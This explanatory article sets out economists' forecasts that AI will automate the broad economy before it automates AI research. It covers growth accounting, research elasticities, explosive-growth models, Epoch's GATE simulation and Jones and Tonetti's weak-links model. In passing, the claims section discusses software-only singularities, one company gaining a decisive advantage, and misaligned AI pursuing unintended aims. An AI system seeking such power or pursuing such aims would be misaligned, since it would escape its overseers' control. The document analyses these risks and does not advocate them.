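# Forecasts of AI automating the whole economy without a takeover driven by AI research

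## Two ways AI could transform the economy

Broad automation is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) for work across the whole economy, from bookkeeping and customer service to programming and, in time, manual labour. The researchers Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu expect AI to change the world mainly in this way. They think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow about ten times faster than it does today. They also think such growth would need chips, data and working AI systems in every industry, so no company or AI system could achieve it alone by automating its own research. Many people in the AI industry instead expect the change to begin with the automation of AI research.

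In the research-first picture, a company automates its own research before much else, because AI systems are already good at writing code and at mathematical reasoning, which seem to be most of what an AI researcher does. The automated researchers find better algorithms for turning computing power into ability. The company can then run more researchers, and more capable ones, who find the next improvement sooner. Within months it has AI that surpasses people at every mental task, and the rest of the economy changes only after that. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a fictional company trains AI to speed up AI research, and in the course of 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. In 2028, robots build factories and more robots, as Lifland recounts in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli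 Lifland on AI 2027*.

In the other scenario, AI takes over a few more ordinary tasks each year. When a system becomes reliable enough to process invoices or operate office software, businesses pay for it. AI companies spend the revenue on chips and data centres, which they use to train systems that can do more tasks. Meanwhile, the whole economy produces more, and part of the extra output goes into machines, chip factories and further automation. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) contrasts this reinvestment loop with the feedback loop in software research that people who expect a fast transition usually stress.

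In both scenarios, AI eventually automates research and factories. The scenarios differ in which happens first and in what is scarce. If only good ideas are scarce, a data centre full of automated researchers can supply them while the rest of the economy stays the same. Erdil thinks computing power and data from real work are scarce too. If so, the automated researchers have to wait for chip plants, power stations and customers.

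### The general automation explosion

Erdil and Barnett developed the second picture in a 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (research and development). They were disputing the view that most of AI's value would come from R&D, which they attributed to the heads of three leading AI companies at the time, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Altman's position was the mildest. He had compared AI to the transistor, a discovery that spread throughout the economy, but he too expected AI's effect on scientific progress to surpass all its other effects.

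The essay ends with a four-part forecast, which its authors offer as a replacement for the image of a "country of geniuses in a data center":

1. Over the coming years AI will become able to do more tasks, a few at a time, mainly because companies build more computing infrastructure and only secondarily because researchers have better ideas.
2. Businesses across the economy will therefore use AI for a widening range of work, and this will eventually make growth much faster.
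3. Before any explosive change in the economy, medicine or technology, several disruptive waves of automation will already have reshaped labour markets and public opinion about AI.
4. At every moment, even once AI can speed up science, it will speed up economic, medical and technological progress mainly by automating work other than research.

Erdil and Barnett suggest calling this a "general automation explosion". They predict that the change will be "diffuse", meaning that automation will transform a large share of the economy and not just research jobs. They also predict that it will be "salient", meaning that most people will see it happening and many will find it disruptive, for instance because they lose their jobs.

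The fourth part is the boldest because it applies even after AI has taken over research completely. The Epoch AI essay argues that research depends on many things researchers don't produce, such as the infrastructure for experiments, and that cheap and plentiful infrastructure would do more for science than extra researchers would. The predicted waves of automation are easier to check because they should be plainly visible and arrive before explosive growth. Explosive progress in medicine or technology while most people still had their old jobs would be strong evidence against the essay's view.

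Its authors expect AI companies to earn more from agents that can browse the web and use commercial software than from reasoning models that assist biologists at the level of a Nobel laureate. They warn policymakers not to assume that public opinion will stay as it is until transformative AI arrives. They advise individuals to plan for a world in which AI takes over jobs gradually, over several years or even decades.

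### The authors and Mechanize

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu all worked at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, which Besiroglu co-founded in 2022. On 17 April 2025 they announced their own company, Mechanize. Barnett had already left Epoch, and Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Besiroglu and Erdil would stay for "another month or so". Epoch published Erdil's essay on timelines in its newsletter nine days after the announcement.

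Mechanize builds reinforcement learning (RL) environments and sells them to the leading AI laboratories. Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial, error and reward, and an RL environment is a simulated task with automatic grading. For example, a model might have to debug an application or add a feature to it. A program grades the result, and the laboratory uses the grade as the reward. Mechanize began with software engineering, and its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work.

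The founders presented the company as a bet on their own forecast. In the announcement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that most of the value of AI would come from ordinary labour, and they measured their market by total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Their backers included Nat Friedman, the former head of the code-hosting site GitHub, and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. The people who argue for broad automation have therefore also had a financial stake in it, which is a reason to check their numbers carefully but not to think them wrong. Dyos found criticism of the launch on social media, where the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor and another user saw the launch as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been contributing to the development of more powerful AI.

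In August 2026 Google was negotiating to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology in a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026). By September the deal was done. Besiroglu and, reportedly, more than ten engineers had joined Google DeepMind, and Guive Assadi was running what remained of Mechanize, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Google wanted help with coding, which fits slightly awkwardly with the founders' thesis. Programming is ordinary work that millions of people do, but it is also a large part of AI research, so a company that sets out to automate programming also helps to automate AI research.

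Epoch's staff do not all share this forecast. Erdil writes that most people in the field, "and even many others at Epoch", expect AI to reach transformative abilities much sooner than he does. In March 2025 Epoch released a podcast episode on this subject, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025), with Erdil and Barnett. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* also describes an Epoch discussion in which Erdil defends the long view. It notes that two experts with the same evidence reached substantially different conclusions because they weighed particular AI abilities and historical patterns differently.

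### Some terms from economics and computing

Much of the dispute is about quantities that economists have names for, and a toy economy is enough to introduce them. A production function is a formula that gives an economy's output from its inputs. A common one is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour and A is a measure of productivity. Suppose that K and L are both 100 and A is 1. Output is then 100. If capital and labour both double, output doubles to 200.

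The output elasticity of an input is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by one per cent. In this formula the elasticities are the exponents, so labour's is 0.6. With 10 per cent more labour and the same machines, the toy economy produces about 6 per cent more. Labour's elasticity is also roughly 0.6 in the United States, according to the Epoch AI essay. An AI system that can do a worker's whole job is in effect an addition to L, so the size of labour's elasticity is one reason Erdil and Barnett look first to labour.

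Capital deepening is growth in the machines, buildings and software available to each worker. If capital doubles from 100 to 200 while labour stays at 100, output rises from 100 to about 132, so output per worker grows by about 32 per cent without any new inventions.

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the A in the formula. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they work out how much of a rise in output the extra capital and labour can account for, and call the remainder TFP growth. If capital and labour each grow by 1 per cent in a year and output grows by 3 per cent, the inputs account for 1 percentage point and TFP for the other 2. TFP growth comes from new inventions, but also from better management and the skill people pick up by doing a job, so it is not all due to research.

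The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one per cent. The production function above has an elasticity of exactly 1, and in it a tenfold increase in capital alone raises output from 100 to about 251. More capital always helps, and there is no ceiling. Now take an economy with an elasticity of 0.5, for which one possible formula is

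Y = 2 × K × L / (K + L)

Output is again 100 when K and L are both 100. Ten times the capital raises it only to about 182, and a million times the capital leaves it just short of 200, because labour has become the bottleneck. This happens whenever the elasticity is below 1, so the elasticity matters a lot to whether runaway AI research is possible. The two inputs there are the researchers' thinking and the computing power they need to test their ideas. If the elasticity between them is well below 1, a million automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips will soon be held back by a lack of computing power.

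Compute means computing power. Researchers measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point) or in FLOP per second. *AI 2027* puts the compute used to train GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would take more than 600 years on one chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, or about 23 days on 10,000 such chips running perfectly. Companies also use compute to run finished models for customers (inference) and to try out new ideas before a large training run (experimental compute). Erdil thinks that automated researchers would run short of experimental compute.

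### The claims and how they come apart

The case for broad automation without a takeover driven by AI research consists of at least seven claims:

- Research adds a minor share of economic growth. Investment in equipment and other sources of productivity have together added much more.
- Broad automation can make growth explosive, which here means about ten times faster than today's, or more.
- Automated AI research will not run away alone. The runaway in question is a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.
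- AI will not automate research first. A researcher's whole job takes such a wide range of skills that AI will be able to do many ordinary jobs before it.
- Full automation is decades off. Erdil's yardstick is the full automation of remote work, meaning AI that can do every job a person can do entirely through a computer, and in 2025 his median forecast for it was about 20 years away.
- Power will stay spread among many companies, countries and AI systems. None of them will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others.
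- Misalignment is manageable. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend.

The four-part forecast does not include the claims about power and misalignment. Those claims need arguments from politics and computer science as well as economics, and someone could accept the whole forecast and still be frightened by the result.

Erdil gives a software-only singularity about a 10 per cent chance within a decade, but he finds a broader economic singularity "quite plausible", because a fast-growing world economy would supply the chips and data that a single data centre lacks. He defines a software-only singularity as algorithmic progress becoming ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubles. He calls his reasons for the low figure "not very strong", and says that if they are wrong, a software-only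 singularity is about as likely as not.

A forecaster can expect AI research to be automated first and still expect the transformation to unfold slowly. *AI 2027* is named for the year its authors considered most likely, but they later explained that their medians were somewhat later. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put Kokotajlo's median for AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly all mental work at about 2030, two years later than at publication, and his own at about 2035, though he thought recent progress might pull the dates forward a little. Both still expected AI research to be automated first. Lifland also allowed that the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes about a year in the scenario, might take ten.

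The historical share of research in growth is an average over whole economies and several decades. AI research might be an exception because its product can do more of the same research, whereas a better drug does not discover the next drug. Erdil and Barnett recognise this, and the Epoch AI essay makes a separate argument about AI research, based on its need for experiments. If that argument failed, a runaway could still happen even if their growth accounting were correct.

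Broad automation also does not guarantee that power will be widely shared. AI could do the work in every shop, office and warehouse of a country while three companies owned all the models and the chips they run on. Automation would then be as diffuse as Erdil and Barnett predict, but those companies would control it. That economy could also have a misalignment problem, since a fault in one widely used model would appear in thousands of workplaces at once. Conversely, a single company could be far ahead of everyone else and have AI systems that do exactly what it wants.

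So the claims need separate evidence. Even if each of the seven had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were statistically independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 21 per cent.

They are not quite independent, though. Erdil's long timelines rest partly on his doubts about a software-only singularity. He expects no large acceleration until AI has automated much of the economy, so he sees little that could bring full automation forward. Someone who accepted a software-only singularity would have to shorten those timelines. They would also have to reconsider whether power would stay spread out, because a company's automated researchers could improve themselves on its own chips without waiting for the rest of the economy.

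## How much economic growth comes from research and development

The claim that research adds only a minor share of economic growth rests on a short calculation with American statistics. In the Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett work out how much of the growth in labour productivity, meaning output per hour of work, came from spending on research between 1988 and 2022. The calculation has five steps:

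1. Labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year.
2. Capital deepening accounted for around half of this growth, and TFP growth for about 0.8 percentage points.
3. Private firms' research accounted for about 0.2 of those 0.8 points.
4. Public research accounted for a quarter of TFP growth, which is another 0.2 points.
5. All research together therefore accounted for about 0.4 points out of 1.9, or roughly 20 per cent.

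After a year of such growth, a worker who produces $50 of output an hour would produce 95 cents more, 20 cents of it due to research. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the remaining TFP growth to better management, learning by doing and the spread of knowledge. Changes in the age and education of the workforce added about 0.3 percentage points a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the latest edition of the statistics used in the calculation.

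The Bureau rounds to one decimal place, so its 0.2 for private research could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25. Rounding alone could therefore put the 20 per cent off by two or three points in either direction, though the assumptions matter more.

### How economists measure private and public research

The Bureau's 0.2 points cover only spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people other than those who paid for it. *R&D and Productivity Growth* (Sveikauskas 2007) gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. One company launched the first statin in 1987 and showed that it was safe and reduced deaths from heart disease. A competitor later produced a better statin and took over the market. By then the first company earned little from its early research, but the whole industry still depended on that research.

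Nobody can observe spillovers directly. The Bureau keeps a running total of past research, which rises with new spending and falls as old knowledge goes out of date. It then calculates

contribution to growth = r × ΔR / Y

where ΔR is the year's increase in the total, Y is the previous year's output and r is the rate of return. Suppose output is $100 and the stock of research grows by 67 cents. At a return of 30 per cent, research adds 20 cents of output, or 0.2 per cent. The 30 per cent is an assumption, which the Bureau chose after reviewing a large group of studies, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) explains. Sveikauskas put the private return at 25 per cent and the return to society as a whole at 65 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent for spillovers. With that figure, private research would contribute 0.27 points.

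A company also profits from its own research. American statistics treat research as an asset, like a building, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts this direct return under capital deepening. The Bureau's *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* advises readers who want the total effect to combine the two measures, which Erdil and Barnett did not do. The Bureau puts the direct contribution at 0.1 points a year, and a more exact series, *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, implies 0.13.

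The estimate for public research comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens's *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They examined every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five American agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They selected those that were largely unexpected and that other economic events did not seem to explain, then followed TFP for up to 15 years after each one. When a non-military budget increase raised the stock of government research by 1 per cent, TFP eventually rose by about 0.2 per cent. Most of the gain took at least eight years to appear.

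Some of that gain came from schools, roads and power systems, because state and local governments built more of them after research budgets rose. After excluding the effect of this infrastructure, Fieldhouse and Mertens found an output elasticity of 0.11 for government research. They could not establish whether military research had a positive effect. The breadth of their method is a strength because, as Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, a study of a single government programme may not be representative of public research in general.

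In their 2023 paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens attributed a quarter of TFP growth to government research, the share Erdil and Barnett used. They lowered it to a fifth in a December 2025 revision. This barely affects the 20 per cent figure, because both shares are postwar averages and the revised paper has separate estimates for recent decades. In those estimates, government research contributed 0.19 percentage points a year to TFP growth in both 1990–2009 and 2010–2021, compared with 0.48 points in 1947–1969, when government research grew much faster.

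The return on public research is less certain than these decimals suggest. In its 2012 note, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumed a return of only 10 per cent, while Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate 140 to 210 per cent for non-military research. The Bureau relied on essentially one study and reasoned that much university and government research has no commercial aim, though it also noted that a few successes, such as the internet, must have been worth an enormous amount. Fieldhouse and Mertens's method includes those successes as well as the failures, so their estimate seems the better guide. But it is much less certain without the years around 1960, when the space race caused unusually large changes in research budgets.

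With the newer figures and the direct return included, research contributed 0.52 percentage points a year (0.2 + 0.13 + 0.19) to labour productivity growth. Labour productivity grew by 2.0 per cent a year from 1987 to 2024, so research's share of that growth rises to 26 per cent.

This estimate may be too high or too low. Sveikauskas warns that when companies build on publicly funded science, counting public and private research in full counts some of the benefit twice. But most studies leave out foreign research, which also makes American workers more productive. Erdil and Barnett also list the spread of knowledge as a source of growth separate from research, although some of that knowledge comes from research, as when a factory copies a new process developed by a rival's engineers.

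### Machines that companies buy because of research

Growth accounting assigns each gain to its immediate cause. If research leads to a better machine and a company buys it, the gain is attributed to the purchase rather than the research, as the Bureau acknowledges in its note. Computers and similar equipment accounted for about 0.3 of the 0.9 percentage points that capital deepening added to annual American productivity growth. Companies bought so much of this equipment largely because research had made computing cheap.

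The Solow model, the standard textbook model of long-run growth, shows how large this effect could be. It assumes that people invest a constant share of what the economy produces. When technology improves, output rises, so investment rises too, and the stock of machines grows until it has caught up with output. With a capital share of 0.4, growth accounting gives

growth of output per worker = TFP growth + 0.4 × growth of capital per worker

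In the long run, capital per worker grows at the same rate as output per worker. TFP growth is then 0.6 times the growth of output per worker, so each percentage point of TFP growth eventually adds 1/0.6, or about 1.67, points to the growth of output per worker. Research's 0.4 points of TFP growth therefore add 0.67 points, which is 35 per cent of the 1.9 per cent growth rate. With 0.52 points and growth of 2.0 per cent instead, the share is about 43 per cent.

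The model fits the American figures well. TFP growth of 0.9 points and workforce changes of 0.3 points add up to 1.2, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.0 per cent, the actual growth of labour productivity. The fit is partly luck, because capital grew by 3.4 per cent a year and output by 2.9, whereas in the model they grow at the same rate. Still, much of the capital deepening that Erdil and Barnett contrasted with research probably resulted from better technology.

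This correction raises research's share by about two-thirds, but not to a majority. It also supports the research-first view less than it might seem to, because investment responds the same way to anything that raises output. Better management or a large supply of AI workers would also lead companies to buy more machines.

Research can account for most economic growth only if it explains most growth in total factor productivity (TFP). If research explained all TFP growth, the Solow calculation would attribute about 70 per cent of the growth in labour productivity to it. Erdil and Barnett call that assumption unsupported, and argue that TFP differs between countries and periods for many reasons that have little to do with research. They are surely right about comparisons between countries, since a badly run factory can own the latest machines. Their argument is weaker for growth over many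 decades in a country that already uses the best technology, because better management alone could hardly keep raising productivity there. Erdil and Barnett themselves call new technologies essential for long-run growth, and deny only that formal research produces most of the gain.

### What more labour and more research would add

An input's share of past growth also depends on how fast that input grew. An input can have a large effect on output and still have contributed little if its quantity grew little. Elasticities avoid this problem. Erdil and Barnett think labour's elasticity of 0.6 is probably about five times that of research, which would make research's about 0.12.

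Erdil and Barnett also consider a higher figure, based on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). That paper treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity, and finds that the number has risen sharply while productivity has fallen. Maintaining the rate at which chip density doubles, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to Erdil and Barnett, the paper's estimates imply an elasticity of about 0.3 if research is responsible for all TFP growth.

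*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) uses a simpler calculation. It divides the annual growth of the stock of ideas, 1.61 per cent, by that of research effort, 4.2 per cent, to get an elasticity of 0.38. This figure is probably too high, because the method attributes every improvement in productivity to research, including those due to better management.

The table shows how much output grows when one input grows and everything else stays the same. The multiple is the factor by which the input grows, raised to the power of its elasticity, so doubling labour multiplies output by 2^0.6, or 1.52.

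| Input | Elasticity | Output after doubling the input | After a tenfold increase | After a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.6 | 1.52 times | 4.0 times | 63 times |
| Research, on Erdil and Barnett's figure | 0.12 | 1.09 times | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Research, on the assumptions of Bloom and colleagues | 0.3 | 1.23 times | 2.0 times | 7.9 times |

Labour is ahead in every column, which is the core of Erdil and Barnett's case. But the last column also shows that research's 20 per cent share of past growth is a poor guide to the effects of automated research. There, research alone would raise output almost eightfold over 20 years, or about 11 per cent a year. Erdil and Barnett accept part of this, agreeing that a technology which automated all research and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

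The estimates in the last column are not very reliable, however, because a thousandfold increase is far outside past experience. The stock of private research in the United States grew by 4.7 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024, to only about five and a half times its original size. With a thousand times as many researchers, the elasticity might fall, because they would often duplicate each other's work or wait for the same laboratories. It might also rise, if the new researchers could attempt projects too large for any human team. The figure for labour is no more reliable, since no economy has ever had a thousand times as many workers using the same machines. AI research complicates the estimates further, because its results can produce more automated researchers.

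### Where one more worker would help most

An additional worker may add more in research than in ordinary work, even though labour has the larger elasticity, because raising the number of ordinary workers by 1 per cent takes far more people than raising the number of researchers by 1 per cent. Erdil and Barnett themselves note that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour.

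Suppose an economy has 100 million ordinary workers and 5 million researchers, all on the same pay, and gains a million AI workers who are as good as people at either job. If they all do ordinary work, they enlarge that workforce by 1 per cent and raise output by about 0.6 per cent. If they all do research, they enlarge the research workforce by 20 per cent and eventually raise output by about 2.2 per cent, nearly four times as much, even with Erdil and Barnett's low elasticity of 0.12. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain from research is about 5.6 per cent.

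This example overstates the gain from research in two ways. It credits researchers with everything that research achieves, including what depends on laboratories and equipment. If equipment accounted for half of the elasticity, the gain would be 1.1 per cent, still almost twice the gain from ordinary work. The example also ignores how long research takes to have an effect. An AI system that processes invoices is useful on its first day, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens found that public research took eight years or more to have its full effect.

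An extra dollar, like the extra worker in the example, probably does more good in research than in most other uses. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite a calculation by the economists Jones and Summers that research as a whole, public and private, returns 67 per cent a year to society. They compare this with an official estimate of 12.4 per cent for public infrastructure.

But the advantage shrinks as research expands. With elasticities of 0.6 for ordinary work and 0.12 for research, a new worker adds the same amount in either job once there is one researcher for every five ordinary workers. The economy in the example would reach that point after putting its first 15 million AI workers into research. From then on, it would do best to send five out of every six new workers into ordinary jobs. With an elasticity of 0.3 for research, the share going into ordinary jobs would be two out of three. So even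 if the first AI workers should go into research, most AI work could still belong elsewhere once there is a lot of it.

### Who gains from research

Another reason Erdil and Barnett expect AI to work mostly outside research is that companies decide where to use it, and a company that does research keeps only a small part of the benefit. Sveikauskas concludes that spillovers make up about three-fifths of the total return to research, and gives microprocessors as an example. Whenever the leading manufacturer introduced a new chip, its rival soon matched it and prices fell, so most of the benefit went to customers. A business that automates its own bookkeeping keeps more of the saving, at least until its competitors do the same.

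They support their ranking with figures on spending. Capital deepening accounted for about 50 per cent of productivity growth and private research for about 10 per cent. If both have equally steep diminishing returns, companies should spend about five times as much on capital as on research, which matches their actual spending of about $5 trillion and $1 trillion a year. But the 10 per cent consists of spillovers, which a company has no commercial reason to pay for. Using the direct return to research instead is a better comparison and gives a ratio of about six to one, also close to actual spending. This suggests that companies invest according to what research is worth to them, so their budgets are a poor measure of what it is worth to society.

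For the same reason, this argument is better for forecasting AI companies' revenue than for judging where AI would do the most good. It also applies less to governments, which collect taxes on the gains wherever they arise. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that public non-military research pays for itself in the long run if the government collects at least 9 cents in tax from each extra dollar of GDP. Governments may also want research for military reasons, regardless of its effect on growth. If they bought automated research on a large scale, more of the world's AI might be used for research than we would expect from private profits alone.

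### Cures and other benefits outside GDP

All of these figures concern measured output, which leaves out much of what people want from research. GDP counts a $20 vaccine as $20, however many years of life it saves. Sveikauskas notes that economic statistics generally omit benefits without a market price, including clean air and some medical advances. One reader of the Epoch AI essay raised this objection by asking Barnett whether he wouldn't value curing all diseases and ending ageing more than broad automation.

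Barnett replied that by "less value" he and Erdil meant only that automating research alone would raise economic output by much less than automating labour in general. This claim about elasticities can be true even if a cure for cancer is worth more to humanity than its effect on GDP. Barnett's reply made the thesis more precise, but he also conceded that the growth figures cannot show which use of AI would be best for people.

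Barnett's other reply was that technological progress depends on formal research and also on the tools and the many other people needed to develop an invention and bring it into use. A new drug, for example, needs clinical trials, factories and doctors who know how to prescribe it before it can help patients. If AI did all this work, medicine could advance faster even with the same number of researchers.

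Another critic answered that many of these other requirements come from human limits. People take nearly three decades to become scientists, can concentrate for only a few hours a day and can keep only a few things in mind at once. Few understand a given invention well enough to introduce it into an existing business. AI could remove such limits in research and in the work around it. Past statistics cannot show how much faster progress would then be, because they all come from economies in which people did both kinds of work.

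## How automating ordinary work could make growth explosive

An economy can use part of its output to build more machines but not more workers, which limits how much the extra machines can raise output. In a simple model, output is Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6, where A is productivity, K is the stock of machines and L is a fixed number of workers. If the economy saves 30 per cent of its output and 5 per cent of its machines wear out each year, it will grow until its machines are worth six years' output. After that, all its savings go into replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops unless productivity rises.

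AI workers would remove this limit. An AI worker consists of chips, electricity and software, plus a robot body for manual jobs, and a company can buy more of each, so labour becomes a kind of capital. This is the core of the case for explosive growth, and it holds even if no AI does research.

### Growth when savings can buy workers

Let H be the number of human workers and N the number of AI workers who are just as good at every job. Output is then

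Y = A × K^0.4 × (H + N)^0.6

If an AI worker costs c dollars to build, the economy's total capital is W = K + cN. Once AI workers greatly outnumber people, H hardly matters. Companies then do best to put 40 per cent of W into ordinary capital and 60 per cent into AI workers, which gives

Y = B × W, where B = 0.51 × A / c^0.6

B is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. It stays the same however large W becomes, because each new machine comes with a new worker to run it. If s is the share of output saved and δ the share of capital that wears out each year, then

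growth = s × B − δ

If the economy saves 30 per cent of its output and capital depreciates by 5 per cent a year, growth is 5 per cent a year when a unit of capital produces a third of a unit of output a year, and 25 per cent when it produces a full unit. So AI workers make growth explosive only if they are cheap. Raising output per unit of capital, B, from a third to one would require the cost of an AI worker to fall by a factor of about six.

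Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimated how cheap is cheap enough. They define explosive growth as a rise in world output of at least 30 per cent a year. Using American figures and an elasticity of 0.7 for labour, they find that growth reaches this threshold if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices. A saving rate of 20 per cent, which Western countries have often reached, would then be enough for explosive growth. But if the brain performs 10^16 FLOP per second, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computing power to halve about every two and a half years,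 which would reduce the $150,000 to about $9,400 in ten years.

The calculation leaves out two large costs, chip depreciation and robots. If chips depreciate by 30 per cent a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40 per cent. An industrial welding robot cost about $100,000 when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, and if every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be about 83 per cent. For manual work, the argument therefore depends on robots that are much cheaper or that each replace several people.

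Another objection is that a larger workforce mostly makes more of the same goods, and people may not want ten times as much of what they already have. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, but reply that output would rise enormously if everyone lived as the richest people in their country do now, which would require no new inventions.

### Why growth would accelerate

So far, B and growth have both been constant, but B may rise as the economy expands. Manufacturers learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. A larger market spreads the cost of designing a product over more buyers and supports more specialised suppliers. Some of the additional AI workers will also do research.

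Erdil and Besiroglu measure this effect with a research elasticity of about 0.32, which they derive from Bloom and colleagues' estimates. The table shows how fast the capital stock grows in an economy that starts at 5 per cent growth, if research inputs keep pace with capital and the gains arrive immediately. It gives results for this elasticity and for the 0.12 that Erdil and Barnett later preferred.

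| Capital stock | No productivity gains | Elasticity of 0.12 | Elasticity of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% a year | 5% a year | 5% a year |
| 10 times larger | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| 100 times larger | 5% | 12% | 39% |

With an elasticity of 0.32, the first tenfold increase in capital takes about 26 years, the next about 10 and the one after that about 4. After 43 years the formula gives infinite output. Output cannot be infinite, so some limit the formula omits would have to slow growth before then.

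The same feedback may explain why growth sped up over most of recorded history. A richer economy could feed more people, and more people produced more ideas. This feedback stopped when people in rich countries began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it, because more output would again mean more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument relatively strong, although they admit that it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

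### Epoch's simulation of gradual automation

These formulas describe an economy in which AI can already do everything. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the years before that, when AI can do only some tasks. It has three connected modules:

- In the AI development module, spending on chips, data centres and research produces effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
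- In the automation module, the effective compute used for training determines how many kinds of task AI can do. The compute used to run the trained systems determines how many digital workers are available for each.
- In the macroeconomic module, people, AI and capital produce output. Part of this output pays for more AI development, which closes the loop.

Expanding too quickly is costly in *GATE*, and users can add limits such as scarce energy or land. They can also choose whether people whose tasks AI takes over all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce for good.

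The model's boldest assumption is that an imaginary planner, who knows in advance what each amount of compute will achieve, chooses how much to save and invest for the benefit of a typical household. Real investors don't know this and would probably spend less. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain too, which Epoch's researchers expect would usually slow both investment and automation. Another setting reduces research spending to account for benefits that spill over to others.

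*GATE* produces a separate path for each set of assumptions, so it is a tool for comparing scenarios, not a forecast. Its general result is that reinvestment can accelerate growth even when expansion is costly and some tasks are hard to automate. The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. Epoch's researchers list several omissions, which bias the results in different directions. The model leaves out possible shortages of training data and the difference between manual and mental tasks, which probably makes automation too fast. But it leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI, which makes growth too slow.

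### Work that only people can do

The most serious challenge to explosive growth comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They treat production as a chain of necessary tasks. A person or a machine can do each task, but doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant with a thousand robot waiters and one human cook still serves few meals. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links" and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

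Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth partly supports Erdil and Barnett. They estimate that if American businesses had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost, even though the machines kept improving. Growth came mainly from moving machines into more kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti measured this spread by asking ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate when businesses automated them, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the amount by which they think machines improved faster than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to almost nothing.

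The model can be used to estimate how much a "country of geniuses in a data center" would raise output. Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, and with the elasticities Jones and Tonetti favour, an unlimited supply of it would raise output by at most 2 per cent. If AI did all the work that people do on computers, which they put at a third of GDP, and did it infinitely well, output would rise by only about 18 per cent. This calculation leaves out any inventions that might follow and assumes the displaced office workers stay idle. If they took up the remaining human work and were good at it, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 per cent.

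Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas produce more automation. In the slow case, automation continues at its historical pace. Their January 2026 version became known for the result that output would be only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than if growth stayed constant, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. They revised the 2060 figure to 13 per cent in March, then to 15 per cent in the slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026). The 2040 figure has barely changed.

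In the fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have. In Jones's May slides, annual growth then passes 7 per cent around 2030 and reaches 13 per cent by 2040. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some necessary tasks always need people. The weak-links model therefore allows explosive growth, but only once the last bottlenecks are gone.

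### How high the ceiling is

Suppose a tenth of all tasks must always be done by humans, while AI does an unlimited amount of everything else. If every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold, because moving all workers into the human tasks puts ten times as many people on them.

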